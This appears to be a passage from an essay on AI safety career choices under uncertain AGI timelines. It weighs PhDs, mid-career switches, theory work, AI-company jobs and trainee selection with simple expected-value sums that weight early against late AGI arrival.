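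Someone who applies for a doctorate in December 2026 will probably start around September 2027 and finish between 2030 and 2034. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines*, by an adviser at 80,000 Hours, uses forecasts from early 2023 to calculate how much value a career would lose if it were delayed by six years. In those forecasts, AGI had a 41% chance of arriving after January 2029 and a 9% chance of having already arrived. A career delayed until 2029 would keep 41 ÷ 91, or 45%, of its value, so the delay would have to make the person about 2.2 times as effective to make up for the loss.

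For someone who finishes at the end of 2032, Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 implies a factor of 2.7, and Ord's implies about 1.4. The adviser thinks this kind of calculation overstates the loss, because doctoral students also do research. The supervisor, the project and the student's suitability for the work can matter more than the forecast.

One commenter objected that a year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year in ten years, because the field is growing. The adviser replied that a doctorate replaces a person's least experienced working years rather than delaying their whole career. Researchers who lead others may also become more useful as juniors join. In the example of the senior researcher and the newcomer, the weights already include neglectedness, so the newcomer shouldn't count it again as a reason against training.

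The value of a doctorate also depends on what else the student could do. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave argues that a doctorate is a strong way to learn to develop and judge research ideas, a skill people need to lead research. He thinks independent research and engineering-focused jobs usually teach this skill much less well.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, whose author left a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, puts more weight on what universities lack. Academics have little computing power and no access to unreleased models, and they may spend years on a problem that people inside AI companies know is unimportant. But the post agrees that the freedom to try ideas and watch them fail builds good research judgement. It also says that mid-to-high-tier doctoral programmes are often easier to get into than AI safety organisations.

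So a doctorate looks much better for someone who would otherwise work alone than for someone with an offer from a strong research team. If the newcomer in the example took a job now and achieved 1 unit if AI came early and x units if it came late, the job would score 0.6 + 0.4x. A doctorate that helped only if AI came late would score 2.4. The job is better if x is above 4.5, meaning that, if AI came late, learning at work would let the newcomer achieve more than three-quarters as much as the doctorate would.

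A doctorate is also easier to leave than to enter, so someone can start one and leave if AI seems close. Fortune (2025) reports that a University of Chicago student with no professional experience left for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. Safety jobs may be harder to get, and leaving is difficult for other reasons. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* was written by someone who planned, before starting a PhD, to reconsider it later, and who did leave. The writer still thinks many students who should quit don't.

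Undergraduates face the same choice on a smaller scale. A demanding course that takes 300 hours uses less than 0.4% of an 80,000-hour career, but 3% of a career that lasts five years. In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate describes avoiding most time-consuming courses to do AI safety research, and now regrets not taking more advanced statistics. The graduate asked friends who were thinking of leaving university, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate considered a full-time job in AI safety a good reason to leave, but not studying alone while looking for one.

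#### Two ways the newcomer's sum could be wrong

Newcomers may be able to contribute sooner than the example assumes. A commenter on the forum exercise knew of a few people who had done useful work in their first year, though most already had a machine learning background. Todd says people can move into some non-research jobs in AI safety within a couple of months, and organisations particularly need operations and communications staff.

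A newcomer who gets a job may also displace somebody almost as good. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 applications for about 120 places in the summer 2026 round of MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers. A successful applicant adds only the difference between their work and what the next person on the list would have done. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that a university place, by contrast, might otherwise go to someone with no interest in AI safety, in which case all of the student's safety work is extra.

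AI could also make a newcomer's training obsolete before transformative AI arrives. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues judged that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, but a student who starts a doctorate that year may not finish until 2032. Even if the world changes slowly after the AI researcher arrives, there may be little demand for people who can run experiments. The ability to choose good questions, an established reputation and a position of responsibility may stay valuable for longer, but nobody knows how much longer. The same problem affects any training whose benefits end at a certain date, such as the master's degree in tlevin's calculation.

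If the newcomer could achieve 2 units instead of 1 with early arrival, the scores would be 1.2 for early arrival and 2.4 for late. If AI instead halved the value of the training, they would be 0.6 and 1.2. Late arrival is still the better bet in both cases, but if both changes happened, the scores would tie at 1.2. Someone who can already do useful work and would spend five years learning skills that AI may soon have should therefore be much less confident about betting on late arrival.

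### People changing field in mid-career

Experienced people from other fields can use some of their skills in AI safety immediately. A security engineer can protect a model's weights, and a manager can run a research team. Over time they will learn more about AI safety and meet more people in it, but their technical knowledge and contacts from their old field may fade.

A career changer might achieve 4 units if AI comes early and 7 if it comes late. Weighting these at 60% and 40% gives scores of 2.4 and 2.8. Betting on late arrival scores slightly higher, but raising the weight on early arrival to 65% would reverse the result. New forecasts should therefore change a career changer's plans more often than those of the newcomer or the senior researcher. Career changers also lose less if they choose wrongly. Unless one option requires years of retraining, taking the better job probably matters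 more than refining the forecast.

### Theorists with rare skills

Seniority sometimes favors betting on late arrival. Suppose an experienced theorist would achieve 3 units by switching to monitoring, which would help if AI comes soon, but 15 by continuing theoretical work that could help later. With 60% of the weight on early arrival, the scores are 1.8 and 6, so the theorist should stay with theory unless early arrival has more than 83% of the weight. A theorist's knowledge of failed approaches and half-solved problems becomes more useful over time, as do the students who learn from it, but skill at proving well-stated theorems may lose value quickly as AI improves at it.

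Theorists can also do theory that would help if superintelligence arrives early. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks it could arrive within two to three years. According to Reed's 2026 summary of an interview with him, Irving still wants a much broader range of theoretical and empirical alignment research, and wants AI development to slow down. He thinks the companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work when systems go from human-level to superhuman. If a theorist can find a flaw in such a plan within a year, the early figure in the example could be well above 3.

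Ord told Wiblin that people with rare opportunities to build something over a decade shouldn't abandon them just because AI might arrive first. This advice applies more strongly to a theorist whom few people could replace than to someone who merely prefers theory. The theorist should also ask whether the figure of 15 is realistic, since it has to account for the chance that the programme fails.

### Staff inside AI companies

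Staff at AI companies can study unreleased models, hear about problems as they happen and persuade a product team to adopt a fix. They may gain seniority and trust over time. But their access loses value if another company or a government project takes the lead, and their knowledge of one generation of models goes out of date.

Someone in this position might achieve 8 units if AI comes early and 4 if it comes late. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the scores are 4.8 and 1.6, and early arrival remains the better bet until its weight falls below a third. Safety teams at these companies can therefore reasonably choose work that produces results within months, even if they expect AI to take much longer.

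Researchers' money may be more useful later. Forethought favored somewhat longer timelines for funders than for people doing direct work, and it thinks the AI safety community will be fairly rich from investments in AI companies. An AI company employee with valuable shares could spend this year improving a monitor while saving money for projects that would help in 2035.

### Research managers choosing whom to train

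A manager should compare how much training would improve each candidate's work if AI comes early and if it comes late. Suppose there is one training place and two candidates. Training would add 2 units to what an experienced engineer achieves in either case. It would add only half a unit to what a student achieves if AI comes early, but 4 units if it comes late. With a weight of 0.6 on early AI and 0.4 on late AI, the engineer is the slightly better choice, with a weighted gain of 2.0 units against 1.9. With equal weights, the student is better, at 2.25 against 2.0.

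The choice is sensitive to the forecast because training the student takes so long to produce benefits. Wentworth's five-year threshold for training decisions is about this kind of case. If there is time, trained people can train others, which makes the student's place more valuable. The manager's own research time loses value, as does any technical skill that AI soon makes widely available.

MATS has to make this decision on a large scale. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, recorded in early 2026, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd took 2033 as a reasonable median date for AGI but wanted to give extra attention to earlier dates. MATS supports many research directions, including a few moonshots. It distinguishes three kinds of researcher: "connectors" define new research agendas, "iterators" develop them through experiments, and "amplifiers"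 help teams grow. Organisations have wanted iterators most, but this is starting to change as teams grow and AI coding agents make the engineering easier.

Coding agents affect which trainees to choose. They let people with weak engineering skills run experiments sooner, which makes newcomers more useful if AI comes early, and they make long engineering training less valuable. Both are reasons to spend more of a trainee's time on choosing experiments and interpreting results.

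There is little good data on who is available to train. Between the sixth and ninth MATS cohorts, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%. However, MATS describes the opposite trend in its commentary, and its percentages for the tenth cohort add up to 75%, so the figures may contain errors. The data also covers people trying to enter the field, who may differ a lot from those already in it.

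### Choosing the timeline that suits the work

People can pick a timeline because it justifies what they already want to do. One commenter on the forum exercise often heard aspiring researchers say they were choosing a doctorate because they would have almost no impact if AI came soon. The commenter thought these researchers drastically underestimated what they could do, especially outside research. Company staff can have the opposite bias, since short timelines make a well-paid job they enjoy look especially important.

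The exercise includes a warning against changing a forecast to justify a plan. Changing the estimate of what one would achieve may be even easier. A convenient date will conflict with many published forecasts, but nobody publishes an estimate of how much a particular student will achieve by 2036. In the opening example, the senior researcher could justify aiming at late arrival by raising this estimate from 12 units to 16. It would help to ask a colleague who doesn't know the preferred plan to estimate both figures. Trying the work for a few months would also help, because it gives the person evidence about how useful they would be.

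Fear of regret can distort the choice too. Ord observes that people dread feeling like a "chump" after spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete. That could happen even to someone who made the right decision. He also doesn't think uncertainty allows people to pick whichever timeline is most convenient.

Enjoyment still matters. One commenter imagined a person who would have eight times as much impact if AI arrived late but thought early arrival seven times as likely. Planning for late arrival would have only 14% more expected impact, and the commenter worried that working against one's own forecast would be demoralising enough to cancel the gain. A person who expects to be miserable in a doctorate, or bored by building monitors, should lower their estimate of what they would achieve there without changing their forecast of when AI will arrive.
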